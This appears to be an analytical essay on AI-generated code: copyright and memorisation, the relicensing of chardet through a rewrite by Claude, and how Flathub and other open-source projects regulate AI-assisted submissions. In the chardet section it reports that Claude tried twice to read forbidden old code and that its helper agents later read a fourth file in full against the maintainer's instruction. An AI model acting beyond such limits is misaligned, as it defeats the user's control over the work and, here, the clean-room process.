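Memorising the original helped less than one might expect. Fable 5 did no better on tasks with high overlap than on the rest, while the other two did 5 and 10 percentage points better on the high-overlap tasks.

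These rates are probably too high for a typical AI-generated project, because every task asked for a program that already existed. The agent had much less memorized code to draw on when the system administrator asked for an unusual backup job. The rates are more relevant to people who ask for a copy of a well-known program, as many makers of apps and operating systems do.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) looks at what kinds of material code models memorise. Ordinary code made up 57.2% of the snippets in its benchmark, documentation 23.6%, data structures 18.4% and licence text 0.7%. Models mostly produced near-copies rather than exact ones, so a search for identical text would miss much of the memorised material. The amount memorised varied considerably between models. The results were consistent with earlier research, which found that models are more likely to memorise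 text that occurs frequently in their training data.

That could make operating systems a worse case than note-taking apps. Thousands of people have written note-taking apps in different ways, so a model has many examples to learn from. Far fewer have written a driver for a particular network card, and the Linux version may appear in a model's training data thousands of times, because so many people and companies publish modified copies of Linux. Seuros did find code from Linux and the BSDs in SeurOS, although he had used much older models.

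Some resemblance between drivers is innocent, because the hardware dictates much of what they do. Many new kernels are written in Rust, while Linux is mostly in C, so they can't share long runs of identical tokens with it. But translating a program into another language without permission can still infringe copyright, just as translating a novel can. A fair test of Ginux or SlopOS would have to compare the structure of its code with that of Linux, function by function. Until somebody does this, extra copying in operating systems is plausible but unproven.

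### What open-source licences require

Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, let people change the code and even sell it in a closed-source product, as long as they keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Copyleft licences, such as the GPL, also require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. The LGPL is a milder copyleft licence meant for libraries. A closed-source program may use an LGPL library, but modified versions of the library itself must stay under the LGPL.

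Suppose a model writes a 5,000-line photo organiser, including a 30-line function that it memorised from someone else's project. If the original is under the MIT licence, the organiser's maker should add the author's notice. If it is under the GPL, the maker must release the whole organiser under the GPL or replace the 30 lines. If the function is so standard that copyright doesn't protect it, the maker doesn't have to do any of this. The maker probably won't know which case applies, since models don't normally identify the source of their code.

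Some AI tools can flag or block output that resembles public code. The OpenInfra Foundation, which supports open-source software for data centres, tells contributors to turn on any such feature. This is a sensible precaution, but near-copies are harder to catch than exact ones.

In this example the licence matters only because the organiser contains someone's protected code. Without that code, its maker would need nobody's permission. It is therefore hard to accuse AI-generated projects in general of breaking licences, because an accuser has to identify the protected code and where it came from. The contract claims in the Copilot case might extend what licences forbid, but the programmers are suing the companies behind the tool, not the people who use it.

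### The chardet rewrite

The purpose of licence-washing is to escape a licence. The best-documented dispute concerns chardet, a Python library that detects which character encoding a text file uses. Mark Pilgrim adapted it from code by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and released it under the LGPL in 2006. Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012, and it now has over 130 million downloads a month.

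Python's creator considered adding chardet to the language's standard library in 2015, but the LGPL was an obstacle. *Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite* (2026) explains that changing a licence usually requires the consent of everyone who has contributed code, which is nearly impossible to get for an old project. Blanchard had Claude write a new version from scratch, which took five days. He released it under the MIT licence on 2 March 2026 as version 7.0.0. It was 41 times as fast as version 6. Pilgrim objected, and *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) describes a long argument over whether a rewrite by a language model is a legitimate way to remove copyleft conditions.

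The traditional way to do this is a "clean-room" rewrite. One team studies the old program and describes what it does. A second team, which has never seen the code, writes a new program from the description. Compaq copied the behaviour of the IBM PC's built-in software this way in 1982. Blanchard calls his process only an approximation. He had known the old code for more than a decade, and Claude's training data included it. When he asked Claude to describe chardet from memory, it explained the design in detail but got some parts wrong and made up names for steps that had none.

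Blanchard told Claude not to look at the old code and blocked two attempts on the first day. He made exceptions for three files that he had written almost entirely himself. Two days later, helper agents that Claude had started read a fourth file in full, without instruction from him. Of its 567 lines, 510 were Blanchard's, 32 were Pilgrim's and 25 were other people's. Claude had already written the part that detects encodings by then, so reading the file can't have influenced that part, but the process was not a clean room.

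He then compared the versions with JPlag, a tool that universities use to catch plagiarism in programming courses and that ignores formatting and variable names. Version 7 had an average similarity to version 6 of 0.04% and a maximum of 1.30%. The maximum is more informative. Version 6 kept the detection code from version 5.2 unchanged but added so much new material that the average similarity between the two was only 3.3%, while the maximum was 80%. In version 7, JPlag found three matches, totalling 47 tokens, in routine import statements, the setup of a command-line tool and two unrelated lists.

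Blanchard also reports that version 7 has no lines by Pilgrim, compared with 1,207 in version 6. This is weaker evidence, since Git would credit Blanchard with a line that Claude had only reworded.

A program can infringe copyright by copying the structure of another program, even if the two share no text. US judges often test for this in three steps from a 1992 case, *Computer Associates v. Altai*. They break the original program down into levels, from its overall purpose to its individual routines. They remove everything that copyright doesn't protect, such as ideas, standard techniques and anything the task requires. Then they compare what is left with the newer program.

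The old chardet ran dozens of detectors side by side, each keeping a running estimate of how likely its encoding was. Version 7 rules out encodings in 12 successive stages. Both versions contain a table of equivalent encodings and count empty bytes in a similar way, but a judge would probably disregard these similarities as facts and standard techniques. Blanchard also points out that encoding detectors from Google and IBM use much the same approach as version 7.

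Blanchard is defending his own work, but he has published the full transcripts, and some well-qualified outsiders agree with him. Willison (2026) quotes Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, as saying he saw no basis for requiring the new version to be released under the LGPL. He noted that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified any protected material that survived in the new version. No court has ruled on an AI-assisted rewrite of this kind.

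If they are right, chardet contains no stolen code, but the episode should still trouble people who rely on copyleft. Blanchard set out to get rid of a licence and apparently succeeded. Competitors could always rewrite a copyleft library, but most would accept the licence if a rewrite took a programmer six months. They have much less reason to accept it if a rewrite takes five days. Blanchard calls the concern legitimate but adds that free software grew out of reimplementation, since the GNU project rewrote Unix. Haiku and Wine, both of which OSnews has covered, are also reimplementations.

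Much of the anger was about the name. Critics told Blanchard that he could have published the rewrite as a new library and left chardet alone. He replied that keeping the name gave millions of users a faster version without any effort. That is true, but keeping the name also gave the rewrite a reputation that Pilgrim and others had helped build under the LGPL.

### Who owns AI-written code

People who generate a program may not own it either. The OpenInfra Foundation says computer-generated work can't receive copyright, citing March 2023 guidance from the US Copyright Office. Under that guidance, someone who uses AI can still register the parts they wrote themselves, or their creative arrangement of the material, but must disclose the AI-generated material. In a January 2025 report, the Office added that prompts alone generally don't give a person enough control over the output to make them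 its author.

If somebody only typed requests to an AI, the code probably belongs to nobody. The AI company doesn't own it under this rule, and neither do the programmers whose work trained the model, unless the generated code contains their protected code. Other people could copy the program freely, and its maker would struggle to enforce any licence. A hobbyist who put the GPL on an AI-generated kernel might be unable to make a company share its improvements to the kernel.

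Projects that mix human and AI work are harder to judge. Kurtzer chose Ginux's architecture and tests but deliberately wrote none of the code, so he might have a claim to some of the structure and little else. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that businesses are documenting what their engineers contribute and relying more on trade secrets. Blanchard avoided the problem by switching chardet to 0BSD, a licence with no conditions, so he has nothing to enforce.

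### The moral argument

As an editor, Holwerda can object to how AI companies use code even if it is legal. Many programmers gave their code away on the understanding that users would credit them or share improvements in return. AI companies copied it in bulk and built products worth billions without doing either. Hardly anyone who chose a licence in 2010 could have foreseen this use, so publishing code then was not meaningful consent to it. A paid coding agent trained on GPL code may be close to the opposite of what a programmer wanted if they chose that licence to keep their code out of closed products.

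The usual reply is that people learn from code too. Open-source authors invite others to read their work, and nobody credits every program they learned from. In the Anthropic case, Alsup similarly compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write. Chhabria rejected that comparison in the Meta case, because no pupil can produce countless competing works in almost no time.

Chhabria's answer seems to me

 

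the better one as far as harm to authors is concerned. A student who reads a kernel may later report a bug, join the project or teach somebody else. When a company trains a model on the same kernel, the author may get nothing, and Koren and colleagues' model suggests how this could discourage people from sharing. The comparison with learning is still a good answer to a different charge, that everything a model writes is a copy. Learning how schedulers work and then writing one is not copying, whereas retyping somebody's scheduler from memory is, for a person as much as for a model.

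"Theft" is also an awkward word for the harm, because the programmers still have their code. They may have lost credit, control and some of the reward for their work. "Plagiarism" describes the loss of credit better, but it normally means passing off someone's work as one's own, and the makers of vibix, *Rux* and SlopOS openly say that AI wrote their systems.

Even if the training was wrong, the AI companies did it, not the hobbyists who use their models. Holwerda could answer that using the models rewards the companies, just as buying from a factory rewards its treatment of workers. His refusal would then be a boycott, which doesn't require proof that a particular system contains anyone's code and is easier to defend than what he wrote.

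### A typical AI-generated project

Only the complaint about training clearly applies to a Pomodoro timer that someone generated in an afternoon, and it applies equally to everything else the model generates. It is still undecided whether the training was unlawful, and its fairness depends on what one thinks AI companies owe the programmers whose code they used.

The timer may contain a few memorised lines, and some of those may need a notice that its maker hasn't supplied. Measurements so far give no reason to presume that most of its code is copied. Copying is more reasonable to suspect in a clone of a well-known program or a driver with few precedents, so the code is worth checking in those cases. Licence-washing is a poor description of the timer because its maker had no particular licence to avoid.

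Holwerda's statement that such projects "effectively consist of stolen code" is therefore defensible as a moral judgement about how companies train the models, but it goes well beyond the evidence as a description of the code itself.

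## How software repositories have responded

An app store has to decide what to do with each new submission, even though it can't settle whether AI companies wronged the programmers whose code they used. Flathub asks a volunteer to review each one.

### What a reviewer does

Before submitting an application to Flathub, a developer writes the manifest, builds the application and runs a linter, which catches common packaging mistakes. The developer then opens a pull request. According to Flathub's guide, *Submission*, a reviewer may reply with questions and requests for changes. A test build follows once the developer has dealt with them all. If the reviewer approves, the application goes into the store with the next batch. Flathub promises no deadline, because its reviewers are volunteers who often have other work to do on the site.

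Under Flathub's *Requirements*, an application must work, have no obvious faults, and do more than a simple script would. It should ask for as few permissions as possible, and its declared licence must match the one in its source code. Flathub must normally be able to build it from source without a network connection, so the manifest has to list every component. Reviewers can also refuse an application for insecure design, such as ignoring security checks, or for a badly organised codebase.

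A linter can find a missing icon, but someone who understands what the program does has to decide whether a photo organiser needs access to every file on the computer.

Reviewers review each application only once, since updates never return to the submission queue. Accepting a program therefore partly means trusting its developer to fix bugs, move to new runtimes and add nothing harmful, so reviewers have good reason to care how a developer answers questions, even if the first version works perfectly.

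In *How do you classify and reject applications?*, a thread on Flathub's forum, one reviewer says they reviewed close to a thousand submissions in two years, or nearly ten a week. If each took half an hour, which is only a guess, that would be about five unpaid hours a week.

Submissions that take little effort to produce can overload volunteer reviewers even when many of the programs are good. Suppose a store's reviewers have a combined ten hours a week and need half an hour per application, so they can review 20. They used to receive 15 a week, nine of them good, and reviewed them all. Coding agents then add another 45 a week, 12 of them good, which raises the number of good submissions from nine to 21. But if the reviewers take submissions in random order, they get to 20 of the 60 and find about seven good ones, two fewer than before, and the queue grows by 40 a week.

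The reviewers could instead spend two minutes checking whether an agent wrote each submission, and refuse it if so. The checks take two hours, and reviewing the 15 handwritten applications takes seven and a half. The store gets its nine good handwritten applications again, but loses all 12 good ones that people made with agents. A ban makes sense in this example unless an equally quick check can pick out most of those 12.

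Few figures exist on how much work review takes. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, gave some in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). The project was receiving about two reports of security flaws a week. About 20% were AI slop, and only about 5% described a real vulnerability, so curl's developers handled about 20 reports for each real flaw. Without the slop, they would still have handled about 16. Most of the bad reports were not obviously AI-generated, although Stenberg often suspected that AI was behind those too. The figures date from July 2025 and concern security reports, so they are only a rough guide to an app store in 2026.

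### Flathub's ban

Until late May 2026, according to Borisov's *Flathub Now Rejects AI-Assisted Apps and Submissions*, Flathub restricted submissions only if AI had written most of the code without meaningful human involvement, or if the code was poor. The new rule excluded applications with any AI-generated or AI-assisted code or documentation, and it also covered the manifest, build scripts and pull request. Applications already in the store could stay.

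Bart Piotrowski, a Flathub maintainer, explained the change in a post that GamingOnLinux reprinted. The earlier wording was milder because he had reservations about a ban. He thinks AI-written code is inevitable and can be useful, and he had hoped to see more applications whose makers had done more than prompt an agent. Instead, unpleasant exchanges with "entitled submitters" had increased sharply within a month. He wrote that he was tired, and that these submitters acted as if they were giving brilliant software to idiots who rejected it.

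Flathub originally introduced the ban in response to how people behaved towards reviewers. Piotrowski did not mention abandoned projects in that post. In July, Holwerda and Sneddon cited the 73% abandonment rate to defend the existing ban.

Mature, well-maintained projects could still get an exception. OMG! Ubuntu (2026) reported that Piotrowski would look for an engaged community, regular releases and continuous integration (automatic tests that run whenever somebody changes the code). These are sensible signs that a developer intends to keep working on the project. But a new program often needs a place in a store to attract the users that this rule required it to have already.

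OSNews called the ban mostly good news but suspected that the small circle of developers around Flathub and Flatpak might grant each other exceptions while enforcing the rule against outsiders. It questioned whether Flathub would remove a well-known application if a long-standing contributor to GNOME, one of the main Linux desktops, added AI-generated code to it. A published list of exceptions, with reasons, would have largely addressed this concern, but Borisov noted that the documentation didn't specify how Flathub would approve exceptions.

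A commenter on that post planned to distribute QuickTile, a tool for arranging windows, mainly through Flathub. The developer worked on hobby projects irregularly and did not expect QuickTile to count as well maintained. QuickTile had not yet been submitted, but to keep it eligible, the developer wrote a ban on AI into its rules and apologetically closed a couple of proposed changes, losing some useful work. One contained bug fixes and new features, and the other used Claude Opus to help make QuickTile work with GNOME.

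### Objections to the ban

Some of Borisov's readers thought the ban far too broad. One pointed out that Firefox's developers use AI tools to write code and find vulnerabilities, and predicted that Flathub would have little left to offer if it enforced the rule. The ban didn't apply to existing applications such as Firefox, but new ones can also depend on code written with AI. Many developers build desktop programs with Electron, which includes most of Google's Chromium browser, and Google uses AI heavily in its programming. Somebody therefore asked on Flathub's forum, in *How does the new Gen AI policy affect Electron apps?*, whether new Electron applications were still welcome. The people running Flathub replied that they were, because the ban covered an application's own code and not its dependencies.

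That answer kept the ban workable, but it's hard to defend on grounds of quality or principle. Flathub could refuse a notes program for 30 AI-written lines and accept a rival built on Chromium, an entire browser that also contains an unknown amount of AI-written code. The distinction makes more sense as a way to protect reviewers, who deal with the person submitting the notes program but not with Chromium's developers.

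One GamingOnLinux reader supported the ban on legal grounds, because it is still unclear who owns AI-written code. The reader disapprovingly quoted a message from QEMU's developers, who agree that the question is open but think the risk has fallen, since projects that accept AI-assisted code have not run into serious legal trouble.

A stronger objection is that nobody can enforce such a ban. In the thread about rejected applications, a developer who denied being an "AI addict" asked how Flathub had identified the program as AI-generated. The reviewer replied that the source code or the submission showed signs of AI, but that hard proof was impossible because the developer could always deny it. The reviewer apologized in case the developer really hadn't used AI.

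In *Some questions about LLMs*, another reviewer listed some of these signs in Risuko, the revived download manager whose developer usually fixed users' problems within days. Its repository had gained about 80,000 lines of Rust since April, and support for two file-sharing protocols had been added on a single day. The reviewer also noticed wordy commit messages mixed with terse ones, long dashes in the comments, explanations of internal functions that no one would normally document, and no "TODO" notes.

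The developer answered most of the reviewers' objections, saying that the 80,000 lines were a first commit of earlier work, that code merged in one day was not necessarily written in one day, and that there had once been TODO notes. But the developer also said that an AI model had written the documentation comments, which the ban clearly covered. The reviewers were right about the rule, though they had not shown that Risuko was a bad program.

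The reviewer said the strict wording was meant to prevent this sort of "lawyering". Under the old rule, a developer could argue at length about whether AI had written most of the code and how much human input was meaningful. A total ban shortens that argument because a single admitted AI-written comment breaks the rule.

Reviewers' reliance on such clues can also worry careful people. The developer stephan, who asked on the forum what counts as slop, had written an application by hand over two or three months and wanted to combine its commits into one to hide early mistakes. stephan worried that this would look like an agent's work. A reply in *What counts as "AI Slop"?* advised leaving the mistakes visible, since a record of small steps helps reviewers and future contributors understand the program. This is good advice, but an agent can also produce such a record.

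### The change of 8 October

Flathub dropped the ban on 8 October 2026, a little over four months after introducing it. Developers may now submit applications with AI-generated material if they say which parts are AI-generated and roughly how much there is. They don't have to mention using AI for research, discussion or debugging unless some of its output ends up in the application or its packaging.

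Much of the May policy remains in place. Linuxiac reports that manifests still may not contain AI-generated or AI-assisted content, even if the developer discloses it. Developers still may not use AI to open pull requests, describe them or reply to reviewers. Reviewers can refuse an application without a full review because of how much AI-generated material it contains, what that material does, or how hard it would be to review and maintain. OpenNET adds that hiding or misrepresenting AI use can lead to refusal, and repeated violations can lead to a permanent ban.

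The rule now lets developers have an agent write the whole program, but they must prepare the manifest and answer the reviewer's questions themselves. This fits Piotrowski's complaint in May better than the ban did. He was tired of dealing with the submitters, and refusing a conscientious developer's AI-assisted code did not help with that. The rule may be hard on people with poor English, who can no longer let a chatbot write their replies.

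Neither Linuxiac nor OpenNET reports why Flathub changed its mind. One plausible reason is Piotrowski's belief that there will be less and less handwritten code. Robbes and colleagues found traces of coding agents in 72% of the new GitHub projects they examined, so a store that banned all AI-assisted code would have had to refuse much of what developers were making or ignore violations. But this is a guess, and reviewers may have found the ban too much trouble to enforce.

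Flathub was probably still short of volunteers. On 23 October, Piotrowski (2026) announced in *Flathub Discourse is now read-only* the closure of the forum where stephan and the others had asked their questions. He wrote that the forum had become one more place to watch for problems, and that people were waiting there for answers that never came. Developers who want help with a submission now have to ask in a chat channel.

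### What other projects chose

Holwerda reported that Codeberg voted in July to ban AI-generated projects, by 358 to 144 with 14 abstentions. Excluding abstentions, 71% supported the ban. According to Sneddon's *Codeberg members vote to ban AI-generated code* (2026), it covers only software that is "mostly" AI-generated. A developer who used AI for a tenth of a program could therefore keep the code on Codeberg in August, but couldn't submit the program to Flathub without an exception.

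The two organisations also have different problems. Developers can upload code to Codeberg without waiting for a volunteer to approve it, so a ban there saves much less review time. It mainly reflects what members think their nonprofit should support. The voters were members, who may feel more strongly about this than other people who keep code on the site.

System76 tied its rules on AI-generated content to the work of reviewing it. In early October the company banned such content from contributions to its Linux system Pop!_OS and its desktop, COSMIC. OpenNET's *Проекты Pop!_OS и COSMIC запретили приём изменений, созданных через AI* (2026) attributes the ban to the load on maintainers. Beginners were sending more AI-generated changes, which maintainers often rejected after checking them, and the company wanted that time for experienced contributors. It exempted only a collection of add-ons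 by outside developers. Reviewers of that collection don't read an add-on's code, but check that its sandbox, which limits what it can do to the rest of the computer, is set up correctly.

Flathub could not copy this exception entirely, because it also expects reviewers to look for bad design. But the exception suggests that Flathub could also save time by checking less of the code and relying more on the sandbox. Users would then have less protection from programs that lose their work or mishandle passwords they type in.

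KDE, which makes another of the main Linux desktops, failed to agree on a rule in September. A talk at its annual conference had proposed an "AI-native KDE", according to Slashdot's *KDE and GNOME Developers Ponder How to Handle AI-Generated Contributions* (2026), and the developer Nate Graham responded by drafting restrictions. The draft would require contributors to understand AI-generated code fully and the code to be indistinguishable from human work, according to Mills's *KDE AI Policy Thread Locked After Outsiders Banned* (2026). The discussion became so heated that moderators banned two outsiders, and on 23 September they locked and deleted it. A petition called for a complete ban on generative AI in KDE, but Graham said almost none of its signatories contributed to the project.

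Graham's second condition is an unusual answer to the problem of detecting AI-written code. If a reviewer can't tell that AI wrote the code, it has met the standard and nobody needs to investigate. A reviewer can test the first condition by asking the contributor to explain a few decisions. This is slow, but the reviewer also learns whether the contributor could fix the code later.

Debian, one of the oldest Linux systems, voted in August on whether to ban the use of LLMs. Its developers rejected a ban, and its policy encourages disclosure without requiring it, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*. F-Droid, the Android store where tintotint had struggled to find human-written applications, adapted Debian's text for its own proposal. F-Droid's *Interim Policy on Use of Generative AI* would hold AI-assisted work to the same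 standards as any other work. Anyone planning to submit automated bug reports or changes in bulk would need agreement first, and a human would have to oversee the process and take responsibility for the results. This would stop one person from flooding the project, but it wouldn't stop many people from each submitting one bad application.

Solus, a smaller Linux system, allows AI-assisted code if contributors disclose it, test it and take responsibility for it, according to Linuxiac's *Solus Linux Adopts Formal AI and LLM Contribution Policy* (2026). Libreboot, which replaces the firmware that starts a computer, used to ban all AI code. In November it switched to reducing the amount of such code and allowing exceptions when necessary, according to Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026).

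By contrast, the Reddit forum r/opensource adopted a ban in October. A forum ban is likely to hurt solo developers most, since they have no colleagues or marketing budget to help them find their first users. LinuxLinks, a website about Linux software, decides case by case. That is easier for a publication than for an app store, because a publication can only cover a small selection of programs.

Policies changed in different directions in the autumn of 2026, with Flathub and Libreboot abandoning total bans just as System76 and r/opensource were introducing theirs.

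### Comparing the rules

A repository has four main options for protecting its reviewers, and it can combine them. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

| Rule | Reviewer time saved | Good projects lost | How people can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI-written code | A lot, if reviewers refuse on sight | Many, and more as AI use spreads | Hide the AI use |
| Required disclosure | Little, unless reviewers use it to refuse quickly | Few, unless disclosure usually means refusal | Understate the AI's share |
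| Minimum project age | A lot, since checking a date takes seconds | Few, but good projects arrive late | Wait, or fake the history |
| Proof of maintenance | Some, since reviewers have to judge the evidence | New projects and finished ones | Have an agent post regular updates |

Bans look worst when judged by the good projects they exclude. The known cases include Risuko, the improvements to QuickTile, and raspbeguy's front end for server tools, which Flathub refused under the earlier rule. Three cases can't show how common such losses are, and none of these developers had proved that their software would last. But they all cared what happened to it, and under a ban, developers like them must either lie about using AI or leave.

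Disclosure rules can also tempt developers to hide their AI use. Suppose reviewers accept half of the applications whose developers admit to heavy AI use and 80% of those that appear handwritten. If reviewers catch and reject one in five of the developers who hide their AI use, 64% of the concealed applications still get in. Hiding it improves a developer's chances until reviewers catch 37.5% of those who do. Flathub's threat of a permanent ban makes lying riskier, though mostly for developers who plan to submit again. Reviewers could also remove the advantage of hiding AI use by accepting 64% of the disclosed applications.

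Even a rule that people can easily break may be useful to reviewers. In *Disallow or discourage use of "AI" tools* (2025), a discussion on a KDE mailing list, one participant conceded that bad actors would ignore any rule but wanted "a sign to tap on". Reviewers can close a submission with a link to the rule instead of writing an explanation. Petridis (2026), in *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want*, similarly argues that the point of such policies is to shape social norms. This is a fair reply to the objection that an unenforceable ban is pointless, but it doesn't help developers whom reviewers wrongly accuse of breaking the rule.

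Requiring projects to reach a minimum age avoids the need to accuse developers of using AI. Flathub already used a version of this rule. The reviewer in the classification thread suspected AI, but also refused the program because it was less than a month old and had only seven commits. The developer asked whether this meant that nobody could publish a simple but useful program that takes little time to make. Under a minimum-age rule, developers could still publish such a program once it was old enough.

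One OSnews commenter proposed that Flathub require six months of history before a project can be submitted. This would have kept out the projects that Paterakis found abandoned right after submission, because their makers would have lost interest before they were allowed to submit. No reviewer would have had to read the code or guess who wrote it.

A minimum age is easy to fake if it is measured from commit dates. Git, the program most developers use to record changes, lets people give a commit any date, so an agent could invent six months of history in a few minutes. The date GitHub created the repository is much harder to fake. But a repository can sit untouched for six months, so a store would also need some evidence of work.

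Proof of maintenance supplies that evidence and bears directly on what matters to users. But it's easy to misjudge, as the OSnews commenters found when they argued over monthly updates. Answers to real users' bug reports are more convincing than updates, but only a program that already has users can provide them.

A minimum age of a few months, combined with the existing ban on automated replies, looks like the best compromise for a store as short of volunteers as Flathub. Reviewers can check the age quickly, the ban spares them the conversations that wore Piotrowski out, and good developers only have to wait to publish. Disclosure is still worth having for users who want to know what they're installing, even if it saves reviewers little work.

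### Evidence of results

None of these rules has good data on its effects. Paterakis's count can't show whether the ban reduced the number of bad submissions or saved reviewers time. Codeberg's vote measures only support for a rule. In early December, the Solus and Libreboot policies and Flathub's disclosure rule were at most ten weeks old, and F-Droid's and KDE's policies were only proposals.

The closest available evidence of the disclosure rule's effect is a daily count of new applications on Flathub. Flathub Updates' *Recent changes* lists 42 in the three weeks before 8 October, or two a day. It lists five on the day of the change and 15 over the next eight days, or slightly under two a day. The rate barely changed, but eight days is far too short a period to show whether disclosure made a difference. Flathub merges applications in batches after review, so most of those 15 were probably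 in the queue before the rule changed. The count also excludes applications that reviewers refused.

Anyone could get better figures from Flathub's pull requests, which are public and dated, by counting weekly submissions before the ban, during it and since October, and by measuring how long developers waited for an answer. Figures for the hours spent on review would have to come from the reviewers.

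The October rule may also provide the comparison group that Paterakis's count lacked. In spring 2027, a researcher could compare how many of the applications Flathub accepted the previous autumn still had an active developer, among those declared to be mostly AI-written and among the rest. Some developers will have lied about their code, and reviewers will have rejected the weakest programs of both kinds. But none of the developers in the comparison would have given up because Flathub rejected them.
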